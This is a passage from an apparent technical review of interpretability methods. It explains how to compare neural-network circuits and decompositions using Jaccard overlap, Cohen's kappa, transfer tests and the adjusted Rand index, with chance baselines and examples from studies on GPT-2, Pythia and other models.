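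Large subspaces can overlap heavily by chance. A random subspace with r of d dimensions keeps r/d of a vector's squared length on average. By one measure of dimension, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would score about 0.6. Two complete SAE dictionaries usually both span the whole space, so their overlap is 1 regardless of which features they contain. But subspaces make it possible to compare a head with a feature. A head in GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so if a feature's decoder vector lay mostly in that subspace, the overlap would be far above the chance level of 0.08.

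Still, a high overlap shows only that both decompositions have access to the same directions, so it does not support an explanation that gives a role to one particular feature.

### Circuits

The standard measure for circuits is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of nodes or edges that two circuits share, divided by the number in either:

J(C, D) = |C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|

Two circuits of 200 edges with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/350 = 0.14. To judge whether that is high, we need the chance level. If we draw k edges at random twice from a graph with E edges, we expect them to share k²/E, which gives

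J ≈ (k²/E) / (2k − k²/E) = k / (2E − k)

The graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if heads and MLPs are the nodes and each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The expected overlap between two random sets of 200 edges is then 200/64,782, or 0.003, so 0.14 is about 46 times the chance level.

The number of edges depends on how one draws the graph. Pythia-160m has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives it only 11,467 edges, mainly because each head has a single input in that graph. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. In the paper's experiments on several Pythia models, circuits found using words of different frequencies had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. But the circuits contained 31% of all edges in the smallest model and 3% in the largest, so the overlap expected by chance was about 0.18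 and 0.014, respectively. Relative to chance, the circuits in the largest model overlapped more.

Uniform random draws are also a fairly weak baseline. If searches tend to select the same few busy edges whatever the task, two circuits will overlap more than the formula predicts even if they share no mechanism. A difference in size also lowers the Jaccard overlap, which is only 0.25 when a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400.

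The biggest limitation of Jaccard similarity for comparing decompositions is that it only works if both circuits are drawn from the same set of components. A circuit of attention heads and a circuit of SAE features share no nodes by definition. One can match the components first and count matched pairs as shared, but the result then depends on the matching rule and its threshold. One can also describe both circuits in coarser units, such as layers, but this loses most of the explanations' content.

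### Behaviour

Comparing what circuits do avoids this problem, since one can run any two circuits on the same inputs. It can also give a very different answer from comparing their edges. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 1 or −1. Two separate routes, P and Q, each carry x₁ to the output through a chain of nine edges. A single direct edge, R, carries x₂ there with three times the weight, and the output is the sign of the sum:

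y = sign(x₁ + x₁ + 3x₂)

The full network therefore always returns x₂. If we ablate everything outside a circuit by setting it to zero, P alone returns x₁, Q alone also returns x₁, and P and R together return x₂.

| Circuits | Jaccard | Same output when x₁ = x₂ | Same output when x₁ ≠ x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0 | always | always |
| P and P + R | 0.9 | always | never |

P and Q share no edges but behave identically, while P and P + R share nine of ten edges but give opposite answers on half of the inputs, all with x₁ ≠ x₂. A researcher who tested only inputs with x₁ = x₂ would miss this difference, because all three circuits reproduce the full network perfectly on those inputs.

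One way to compare behaviour is to ask whether two circuits succeed and fail on the same inputs. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two circuits that are nearly always right also nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each answer 90 of 100 inputs correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. If they share five of their ten failures, they agree on 90% of inputs and κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they share all ten, κ is 1. In the constructed network, over all four inputs, κ is 1 between P and Q and 0 between P and P + R. The adjusted Rand index similarly corrects for chance agreement between two groupings.

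In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of inputs, excluding the smallest model. Each circuit was right about 88–96% of the time, so pairs would agree on roughly 79–92% of inputs even if their errors were independent. The figures therefore provide little evidence that the circuits fail on the same inputs. The paper instead used them to check whether circuits for the same word frequency agree more often than circuits for different frequencies, and found that they don't.

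Kappa becomes unreliable when the circuits fail on few inputs. If two circuits each fail once in 100 inputs, κ is 1 if they fail on the same input and about −0.01 if they fail on different ones. If neither ever fails, κ is undefined.

### Transfer

The other functional comparison is a transfer test: find a circuit under one condition and run it under another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the main task was to copy a token from earlier in the text, and the conditions were four bands of word frequency and a mixture. The researchers took the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, added those that appeared only in the circuit for one, and measured how much accuracy rose:

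transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition)

In Pythia-160m, accuracy rose by 0.304 on the edges' own condition and by 0.282 on the other conditions, for an efficiency of 0.93. Efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models. So, for example, edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

To check that the test could also give low values, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. Depending on the first token of the prompt, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, they confirmed by direct ablation that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the two routes had a Jaccard overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their size, and a transfer efficiency of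 −0.06. Repeated searches for the same route gave circuits that had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Overlap alone would not have separated the two cases clearly, because the circuits in Pythia-1.4b had an overlap of only 0.37 but a transfer efficiency of 0.97.

Transfer is also an imperfect test of whether two circuits match. Larger circuits tend to transfer better because they contain more of the parts that other conditions require. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were larger and reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer words. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the gain in the denominator is close to zero, as it was in the larger models under zero ablation. Finally, P and Q would transfer perfectly to each other's conditions even though they are physically separate routes, so a transfer test can show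 that two circuits are interchangeable but not that they use the same mechanism.

### How reporting choices change the overlap

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined how much such results depend on decisions that papers often leave unstated. Their models predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For example, given proofs of p and q, the model has to produce the command that proves "p and q". Some tasks need one rule and others combine several. The rules are fixed, and the names and irrelevant premises are random, so Sheng and Fu know exactly which simpler tasks make up each harder one.

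They compared an ordinary transformer with 416 million parameters to a version in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. They varied which graph counts as the circuit: a compact core of MLP neurons and attention outputs, a wider graph that includes the parts that read and write information, or the smallest graph they tested whose loss stays within a budget. They also varied that budget and whether a head's query and key count as one node or two. They compared the circuits by their connections and by their attention heads.

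To compare connections, they grouped edges by layer and type and took the ten highest-scoring groups from each model. On inputs that both models solved, the Jaccard overlap was 0.163. Uniform random draws gave 0.126, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.04). Random draws that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.32). So whether the two models overlap more than chance by this measure depends on the baseline.

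The effect was larger for heads. Sheng and Fu ranked each model's 1,024 heads by the number of selected connections through them and compared the top ten. The overlap was 0.666, largely because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the program chose among them in the order it listed them, so it tended to choose the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. A different scoring method that produced no ties at the cutoff gave 0.006, about the same as random choice. The first version of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, published in July 2026, still listed the set of selected heads among the summaries that "stay stable".

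High overlap can also be uninformative. When Sheng and Fu repeated the search on the same sparse model, the groups of connections overlapped by about 0.8, but random draws from the available groups overlapped by 0.75–0.77. By the formula above, this is roughly the overlap expected by chance when ten items are picked twice from a list of eleven or twelve.

Even which model had the larger circuit depended on the choice of graph. Sheng and Fu compared three training histories. Models trained first on the simple tasks and then on all tasks had the smallest core circuits relative to the number of available nodes. By the loss-budget method, the same models had the largest circuits at the strictest budget and the second largest at every looser one. Fewer than a third of the circuits met the strictest budget, so the ranking at that budget deserves little weight. Merging or separating queries and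 keys did not change the order in this comparison.

The main overlap results compare two different networks rather than two decompositions of one network, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks. But the sensitivity to ties and baselines comes from the comparison method, so it would also affect comparisons of two decompositions. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which graph they report, how they extracted it, how they scored components and broke ties, which random baseline they used, and at what level they compared the circuits.

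## What does the adjusted Rand index measure, and when does it mislead?

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how far two partitions of the same elements agree beyond the level expected by chance. A partition puts every element in exactly one group. The index matters for circuits because explanations often give a role to a group of components. Wang and colleagues, for example, sorted the 26 heads of the GPT-2 small circuit into seven classes. Someone else could sort the same heads differently, and the two explanations would then disagree about which heads share a role.

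### Where the groups come from

One can group components that are active on the same inputs, that have similar effects later in the network, or that the network needs together. These criteria can produce different groups. For example, two features might be active on the same plural nouns but promote different words, so they would share a group by activity but not by effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues group components by joint use. Each rank-one piece in their parameter decomposition belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may extend over several matrices, so they add a step that joins pieces into larger components. A piece counts as in use on a token if its estimated necessity there is above 0.01, and a group counts as in use if any of its pieces is. The method then looks for the partition with the shortest description, measured by

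cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α r)

Here s is the number of tokens on which the group is in use, k is the number of groups, and r is the group's rank, which is roughly the number of pieces in it. One term is for a reader who already has the full list of groups and only needs to know which ones are in use. Naming one of k groups takes log₂ k bits. The other term is for a reader who looks at one token without the list and so needs the weights themselves, which take longer to describe as r grows. The parameter α sets how much this second term counts.

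Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that a name costs 10 bits, and two single pieces are each in use on 100 tokens, 50 of which they share. If they stay separate, they cost 200 × (10 + α). If they merge, the new group is in use on 150 tokens and costs 150 × (10 + 2α), ignoring the slight change in k. At α = 1, merging lowers the cost from 2,200 to 1,800. At α = 10, it raises the cost from 4,000 to 4,500. In general, for two pieces that are in use equally often, merging pays if

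share of uses in common > α / (α + ½ log₂ k)

With 1,024 groups, this threshold is 1/6 at α = 1 and 2/3 at α = 10, so a larger α gives more and smaller groups. Nothing in the network determines which α is correct.

The search for a good partition is also partly random. It starts with every piece in its own group and merges two groups at a time. At each step it ranks all possible merges by cost and picks one at random, usually from the best five or so, to avoid getting stuck with an early bad choice. It continues until one group remains, then returns to the step at which further merging stopped lowering the cost. Two runs on the same pieces can therefore give different partitions, and the ARI is a natural way to compare them. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analyses because they could usually interpret single pieces.

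### Counting pairs

Group labels are arbitrary, so they can't be compared directly across partitions. Group 1 in one partition may be group 2 in the other. Rand (1971), in *Objective Criteria for the Evaluation of Clustering Methods*, instead checked whether each pair of elements is in the same group in each partition.

Take eight components and two partitions of them, {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {1,2,3,5}, {4,6,7,8}. They differ only in that components 4 and 5 have changed places. The contingency table shows how many components each group of one partition shares with each group of the other:

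| | {1,2,3,5} | {4,6,7,8} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| {5,6,7,8} | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A set of m elements contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so all the pair counts follow from this table:

- The eight components form N = 28 pairs.
- The row totals give P = 6 + 6 = 12 pairs that are together in the first partition.
- The column totals give Q = 6 + 6 = 12 pairs that are together in the second.
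- The cells give T = 3 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 6 pairs that are together in both.

This leaves six pairs that are together only in the first partition, six that are together only in the second, and ten that are apart in both. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, either together in both or apart in both, which is (6 + 10)/28 = 0.571.

That figure overstates the agreement, because two random partitions with these group sizes agree on 51% of pairs on average. The problem gets worse with more groups. If we randomly sort 1,000 components into 100 groups of ten, then do it again, the two partitions agree on about 98% of pairs, because almost every pair is in different groups both times. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example with a Rand index of 0.677 and an ARI of −0.014, so the agreement was no better than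 chance.

Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, introduced the correction that is now standard. Their chance model keeps the group sizes of both partitions and shuffles which elements go into which group. Each of the P pairs that are together in the first partition then has a probability of Q/N of being together in the second, so the expected value of T is PQ/N. The index is

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

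The numerator is the number of shared pairs minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is what the numerator would be if the Rand index were 1. In the example, PQ/N is 144/28 = 5.14, so the ARI is (6 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) = 0.125. Subtracting the expected Rand index from the actual one and dividing by one minus the expected value gives the same number.

With two groups of four, the ARI can take only three values. It is 1 if the partitions are identical, 0.125 if they differ by one exchange, and −0.167 if each group splits evenly. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight components for the first group, 2 give an ARI of 1, 32 give 0.125 and 36 give −0.167, so the average is 0, as it should be. Almost half of all shuffles therefore score at least as high as our example, even though 0.125 may seem low for two partitions that differ by one exchange.

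With 80 components in the same proportions (30, 10, 10 and 30 in the table), the ARI is 0.24, and fewer than one shuffle in 50,000 gives a value that high. The index's chance average of 0 doesn't indicate how widely it varies around 0, so it helps to report how many shuffles reach the observed value, especially for small circuits.

### When one partition refines the other

Now compare {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} with the four pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}. The second partition is a refinement of the first: it splits the groups without regrouping anything. Here T = 4, P = 12 and Q = 4, so the expected value of T is 1.71 and

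ARI = (4 − 1.71) / (8 − 1.71) = 0.364

The two partitions are compatible and differ only in how finely they divide the pieces. Two researchers could easily get partitions like these from the same pieces if one used a low α and the other a high α. The ARI is low because it counts as disagreements the eight pairs that only the finer partition separates.

Looking at each direction separately is more informative. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) shows that the ARI is the harmonic mean of two one-sided indices. Each is the share of pairs together in one partition that are also together in the other, corrected for chance. All four pairs in the finer partition are together in the coarser one, which gives 1. Only 4 of the 12 pairs in the coarser partition are together in the finer one, which gives 0.222 after the correction.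 The harmonic mean of 1 and 0.222 is 0.364. Two partitions that conflict could have the same ARI, but then neither one-sided index would be 1.

Entropy offers another way to see this. The conditional entropy H(U|Z) is the number of bits one still needs, on average, to find a component's group in partition U after learning its group in Z. The variation of information adds up both directions:

VI(U, Z) = H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)

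The variation of information is 0 for identical partitions and grows as they diverge. In the first example, three quarters of each group stay together and one quarter goes elsewhere, so knowing an item's group in one partition leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its group in the other. This is true in both directions, so the variation of information is 1.62 bits. In the refinement, the finer group determines the coarser one, which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, but the coarser group leaves two equally likely pairs, which is 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

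A conditional entropy of 0 shows that one partition refines another, but this can be trivial. If every component has its own group, that partition refines every other one. A refinement can also arise by chance, since 9 of the 105 ways to pair up eight components refine the coarser partition. The variation of information isn't corrected for chance either. *Empirical Study of Partitions Similarity Measures*, by Alfalah, Ouarbya and Howroyd, compared it and its normalised version with the Rand index and the ARI. It tested how the measures vary over random partitions, how they react to small changes and whether they depend on dataset size, and found that the ARI did well overall. Those criteria don't include how a measure should treat refinements.

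Adjusted mutual information combines entropy with a correction for chance. The mutual information (MI) is the number of bits that a component's group in one partition reveals about its group in the other, and the adjusted version is

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (upper bound − expected MI)

In the first example, MI is 0.19 bits and averages 0.11 bits after shuffling. The upper bound is 1 bit, so the AMI is 0.083. For the refinement, MI is 1 bit and averages 0.43 bits after shuffling, but the upper bound has to be chosen because the two partitions have different entropies, 1 bit and 2 bits. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, list four options: the smaller entropy, the geometric mean of the two, their ordinary average, or the larger entropy. These give AMIs of 1, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.36, respectively.

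| Measure | Components 4 and 5 exchanged | Groups split into pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| ARI | 0.125 | 0.364 |
| One-sided indices | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.222 and 1 |
| Variation of information | 1.62 bits | 1 bit |
| Conditional entropies | 0.81 and 0.81 bits | 1 and 0 bits |
| AMI | 0.083 | 0.36 to 1, depending on the bound |

The AMI can therefore rate a refinement as perfect agreement or as low as the ARI does, depending on the bound, so readers need to know which one a paper used. It seems best to report both one-sided numbers alongside the ARI when one decomposition is finer than the other.

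### Large groups

The number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so large groups dominate the ARI. Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with 56 elements in two groups of 20, which contain 190 pairs each, and two groups of 8, which contain 28 each. The ARI is 0.90 if two partitions agree on the large groups and completely mix up the small ones, but only 0.36 if they agree on the small groups and mix up the large ones.

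The effect also appears in real data. Warrens and van der Hoef took 336 bacterial proteins in eight known classes and grouped them into four clusters with K-means, a method that sorts points around a fixed number of centres. The ARI was 0.73. Two of the classes contained only two proteins each, and K-means split both, but this had almost no effect on the score.

For circuits, this could be a serious problem, because many decompositions contain a large number of rarely active components. Suppose two partitions of 1,000 components both put the same 900 rarely active ones into one leftover group, and each independently divides the other 100 at random into ten groups of ten. The ARI is above 0.99, although the partitions agree on the 100 interesting components only by chance, and the ARI for those 100 alone averages 0.

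So it makes sense to remove such leftover groups first and then report a score for each remaining group. Warrens and van der Hoef use the share of a group's pairs that stay together in the other partition, and this share can also be corrected for chance. Adjusted mutual information doesn't solve the problem, because they find that measures based on entropy are also sensitive to unequal group sizes, though in a more complicated way.

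### What counts as chance

The standard ARI assumes that a random partition would have the same group sizes as the observed one. Gates and Ahn derive versions for two other assumptions: that a random partition has the same number of groups but any sizes, or that it could be any partition of the elements at all. For the two examples with eight components, their formulas give:

| Random partitions have | Components exchanged | Groups split into pairs |
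|---|---|---|
| the same group sizes | 0.125 | 0.364 |
| the same number of groups | 0.143 | 0.426 |
| no restrictions | −0.283 | 0.144 |

The first example looks slightly better than chance under two of the assumptions and clearly worse under the third, which allows any partition of the eight elements. A random partition of this kind has about four groups on average and puts only 21% of pairs together. Two such partitions agree on 67% of pairs on average, mostly pairs that both keep apart, while our two partitions agree on only 57%.

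The choice affected the results when Gates and Ahn ran K-means 400 times on images of handwritten digits and compared each resulting partition with the true digits. Almost every run gave different group sizes, so they argue against assuming fixed sizes and for fixing only the number of groups. They also keep the true partition unchanged and randomise only the K-means partition. The standard ARI gave consistently higher scores than this version and ranked most of the runs differently.

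Description-length clustering fixes neither the sizes nor the number of groups in advance, so the standard assumption doesn't fit it well. Treating all partitions as equally likely is also unrealistic, because the method would never produce most of them. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) instead treats the elements as a sample from an infinite population, so the group sizes vary by chance. This suits a grouping of text inputs, which are a sample of all possible texts, better than a grouping of a network's components, which are usually the complete set.

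For these reasons, no ARI value is good in general. Warrens and van der Hoef write that such indices are hard to interpret except perhaps near 0 and 1. An ARI of 0.4 could reflect a refinement, a conflict in one large group or many small differences, and it is less likely to arise by chance with 1,000 components than with ten. It is easier to interpret alongside the range that shuffling produces and the ARI between repeated runs of the same grouping method, both on the same data. If repeated runs reach only 0.5, a value of 0.45 between two different methods is weak evidence that the methods themselves differ.

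### Components with several roles

A partition puts each component in only one group, but, as described earlier, neurons and heads often have several roles. Suppose one researcher divides eight components into {1,2,3,4} and {4,5,6,7,8}, with component 4 in both groups, and another divides them into {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}. To use the ARI, the first researcher has to choose one group for component 4. The ARI is 1 if they choose the first group and 0.49 if they choose the second.

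The omega index avoids this choice. It extends pair counting to overlapping groups by counting a pair as an agreement if the two components share the same number of groups in both groupings, and it corrects for chance in the same way as the ARI. Here the groupings agree on 24 of the 28 pairs, all except the pairs of component 4 with 5, 6, 7 and 8. The agreement expected by chance is 49% of pairs, so the index is (0.857 − 0.490)/(1 − 0.490) = 0.72. When no groups overlap, the omega index equals the ARI. Its weakness is that it counts a near match, such as a pair that shares three groups in one grouping and two in the other, as a full disagreement.

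*Adjusted Concordance Index, an extension of the Adjusted Rand index to fuzzy partitions* (2015) adapts the index to components that belong partly to several groups, such as 70% to one and 30% to another. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) proposes a measure that covers both overlapping and nested groups. Because it handles nested groups, it could be used to compare the whole sequence of merges from a description-length clustering, without picking a single α.

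### When the elements are the same

All of these measures require both groupings to contain the same elements. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) met this requirement in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*. They trained networks to predict how real neurons in the retina and the visual cortex respond to images and films. The model has a separate list of weights for each neuron, and the training procedure pushed these lists to form groups. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds and computed the ARI between the resulting groupings. The weights changed with the seed, but the neurons were the same cells, so the researchers didn't have to match neurons across runs.

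In the marmoset retina, where biologists already distinguish several cell types, the ARI between seeds was 0.96. We can learn almost nothing about the rarest type from this score alone, because only 5 of the 145 labelled cells in the retina that Nellen and colleagues examined belonged to it, and they form just 10 of the 4,024 pairs of cells that share a type. Nellen and colleagues also compared the groups with the known labels, which showed that the method separated the rare cells.

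Nobody knows how many cell types the mouse visual cortex has, or whether its cells form distinct types at all. Nellen and colleagues tried 5 to 60 groups. When they grouped the weights during training, the ARI was about twice as high as when they grouped them only afterward, but it didn't peak at any number of groups. They would have expected a peak at the true number of types, so they conclude that these cells probably form a continuum. When they pushed the weights harder to form groups, the groups looked more distinct in plots, but the model's predictions got worse and the ARI stopped improving.

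The same could be true of components in a neural network. A grouping method returns groups even if the components vary continuously, and a moderate ARI doesn't rule out continuous variation.

### When the elements differ

Two decompositions of a network usually have no elements in common. If one consists of heads and the other of SAE features, no element belongs to a group in both, so one cannot fill in the contingency table. The problem arises even when both decompositions come from the same method. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to compare their grouped components across seeds, but each seed produces its own pieces. They used the mean max cosine similarity, which was 0.32. This compares the components' weights but does not measure whether the same pieces are grouped together.

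To use the ARI anyway, one has to find or construct common elements, and each way of doing so loses something.

We can compare any two decompositions of a network by running both on the same inputs and, for each decomposition, grouping the inputs that use the same components. Prompts, for example, would be grouped by the circuit they use. In the two-number network from earlier, basis B divides the four inputs into two groups, since u is active when the numbers are equal and v when they differ. In basis A, both components are always active, so all four inputs form one group. The ARI between these partitions is 0, as it always is when one partition has a single group and the other has more. But B's partition refines A's, and both explanations are exact.

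The main drawback is that the comparison ignores what each component does. Any decomposition with one component for equal numbers and another for different numbers would give the same partition as B, and so an ARI of 1, whatever those components contribute to the output. With real text, inputs may also share components because they have the same topic or length, and two decompositions could produce the same groups for that reason even if they describe the mechanism under study differently.

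**Projecting onto original units.** If both decompositions are of the same MLP layer, one can translate groups of components into groups of neurons, for example by assigning each neuron to the group of features with the largest squared weights on it. The neurons are then the common elements, as the cells were for Nellen and colleagues. This works well if each group depends on its own set of neurons, but many decompositions exist because features do not line up with neurons. A neuron with 40% of its weight in one group, 35% in a second and 25% in a third would count entirely towards the first, and a small change in these shares could move it to the second.

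In the two-number network, u and v each depend equally on h₁ and h₂, so each coordinate is tied between u and v, and the partition depends entirely on how one breaks the ties. Degrees of membership, as in the fuzzy version of the ARI, would at least keep the 40, 35 and 25%. They would not help in the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Projecting onto those coordinates would only introduce a third decomposition.

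One can also match the components of the two decompositions first, by one of the rules described earlier, and compute the ARI with each matched pair as one element. This keeps the components and their roles, so it stays closest to the explanations, but it leaves out components without a match. If 400 of the first decomposition's 1,000 features have a match and the ARI among them is 0.9, that score covers 40% of the first decomposition and possibly a different share of the second.

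Matching also selects the features on which the decompositions already agree, so their groups are likely to agree more than the groups of unmatched features would. A stricter threshold may therefore raise the ARI by removing the difficult cases. It is important to report the share of features left unmatched in each decomposition, ideally for several thresholds, and how much of the behaviour depends on them. If ablating the 600 unmatched features destroys the behaviour, an ARI of 0.9 among the other 400 is weak evidence that the two explanations agree.

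## If the parts stay fixed, how much does the circuit still vary?

As mentioned earlier, Pythia-1.4b's circuits for copying rare and common words have an overlap of 0.37. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds an overlap of only 0.39 between circuits for the same frequency band when the prompts are newly sampled. Most of the difference between the rare-word and common-word circuits would therefore have appeared without any change in frequency, so it is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

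Comparisons between decompositions need the same kind of baseline. A circuit of heads and a circuit of features have to differ more than two circuits of heads would before the difference can be attributed to the decomposition. The studies below all use the model's own units (heads, MLPs and neurons) as parts. Their circuits can still differ because the network may contain several sets of components that can each produce the behaviour, and a search returns only one of them. Researchers may also choose different settings, such as the kind of ablation, and so ask slightly different questions about the network.

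### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that perform the same task but overlap as little as possible. They worked mainly with the edges between heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, and their main task was indirect object identification. Each circuit had to work with every other edge set to zero, which is a stricter test than usual because no information can enter through replacement activations. Their search gave each edge a switch and trained all the switches together. The training favoured circuits that output the right name, used few edges and left the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they added a penalty for reusing its edges and searched again.

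This gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's 32,491 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 0.019. On eight other test sets, covering English grammar and Python function documentation, the overlap was between 0.05 and 0.11 and accuracy was at least 91%.

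The penalty accounts for much of this. Without it, two searches with different seeds gave an overlap of 0.185 on the name task, roughly ten times the chance level. The circuits would also look much more similar if compared by their components rather than their connections. The two low-overlap circuits shared 64% of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either, but this is not far above chance, since each used about 70% of all the nodes and random selections of that size would overlap by 54%.

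Chen and colleagues describe such circuits as mechanisms that each support the task independently, but one of their own measurements makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. A separate second route should have kept the model working, as happens when a network runs two identical circuits side by side. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are essential, or the model's remaining edges interfere with the second circuit once the first is gone. So each circuit is sufficient when it runs alone, but this doesn't show that the intact model has two working copies of the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draws a similar distinction between having several minimal circuits and redundancy in the model itself, and notes that only targeted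 ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence of redundancy.

### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with the penalty. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. But the 11 edges may be a common core, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and those edges alone still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

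From these 11 edges they extracted a circuit of three, with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it cannot distinguish one position from another and should attend to all earlier positions equally. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a "negative" name mover, which lowers the score of a name it attends to. A plausible explanation, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss, is that the head lowers the score of "John" twice because the name occurs twice, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, the same head helps to produce the right answer in the three-edge circuit but works against it in Wang and colleagues' larger circuit for the same task.

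Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They did find accurate ones after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. They infer that the core seems indispensable only if one treats the task as a single whole.

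Splitting the sentences weakens this inference because it makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in one half ("Mary and John … John") and always the second name in the other ("John and Mary … John"). A circuit for one half can copy the name from a fixed position without detecting which name occurs twice. The circuits that avoid the three edges may therefore compute something else.

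### The argument that many circuits must exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. It has four steps:

1. **Local linearity.** Each edge e makes a contribution Jₑ(x) to the logits on prompt x, and the contributions approximately add up. The logits of a circuit C are then a fixed reference plus a sum over the edges it keeps: z_C(x) ≈ z₀(x) + Σ Jₑ(x).
2. **Many subsets.** The number of possible circuits grows extremely fast with the number of edges. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges out of 100.
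3. **Near-equal sums.** All these sums fall within a limited range. Divide the range into small cells, and if there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must land in the same cell and have almost the same logits. If a cell contains enough circuits, two of them must also have few edges in common.
4. **A decision margin.** Small differences in logits do not change the answer. If the right name leads by 1 and no logit moves by as much as 0.5, the right name still wins.

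The third step needs the most scrutiny, because the circuits have to match on every prompt at once. In the example with 100 edges, suppose we track only the difference between two logits, which lies between −10 and 10, and use cells 0.01 wide. One prompt gives 2,000 cells, so each contains billions of circuits on average. Three prompts give 8 billion combinations of cells, with about 2,200 circuits in each on average. With five prompts there are more combinations than circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds.

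The same thing happens for GPT-2 small. The proof tracks the logit of every possible next token, of which this model has 50,257. Even if each logit had only two cells, a single prompt would give 2^50,257 combinations, far more than the 2^32,491 possible sets of edges. Tracking only the difference between the two names' logits makes the guarantee last longer. But there are only roughly 2^7,200 circuits with 1,158 edges, so if a single edge can shift the difference by as much as the width of a cell, the guarantee runs out by about 640 prompts. Matching circuits may still exist. Real contributions are probably correlated and cluster in a small part of the range, which would make matches more common. But whether matches exist would then depend on how the network is built, so counting alone cannot establish it.

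Another gap in the argument is that the counting shows only that two circuits are close to each other, not that either is close to the full model. Both could give the same wrong answer. To exclude this, the proof separately assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's, which is most of what one would want to prove.

Linearity is also a strong assumption. A linear approximation works best for small changes, but these circuits leave out more than 96% of the edges. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a known exception to linearity, since they contribute more when other heads are missing. The proof also omits normalisation, which makes each edge's effect depend on everything else in the residual stream. The evidence that a task can have many circuits therefore comes from the experiments, and the theorem adds only a possible explanation.

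### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoids the uncertainty of a search by using groups of neurons small enough to test completely. The model answers two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To reach the answer, Scar, it has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz also asked the model who the main character is, and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from that run into the run on the two-step question. The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

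Copying all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Twelve random neurons from the same layers never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Depending on the question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons. Among the questions that the full group flipped, there were two subsets without any neuron in common that each flipped the answer alone in:

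- 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B
- 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B
- 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B

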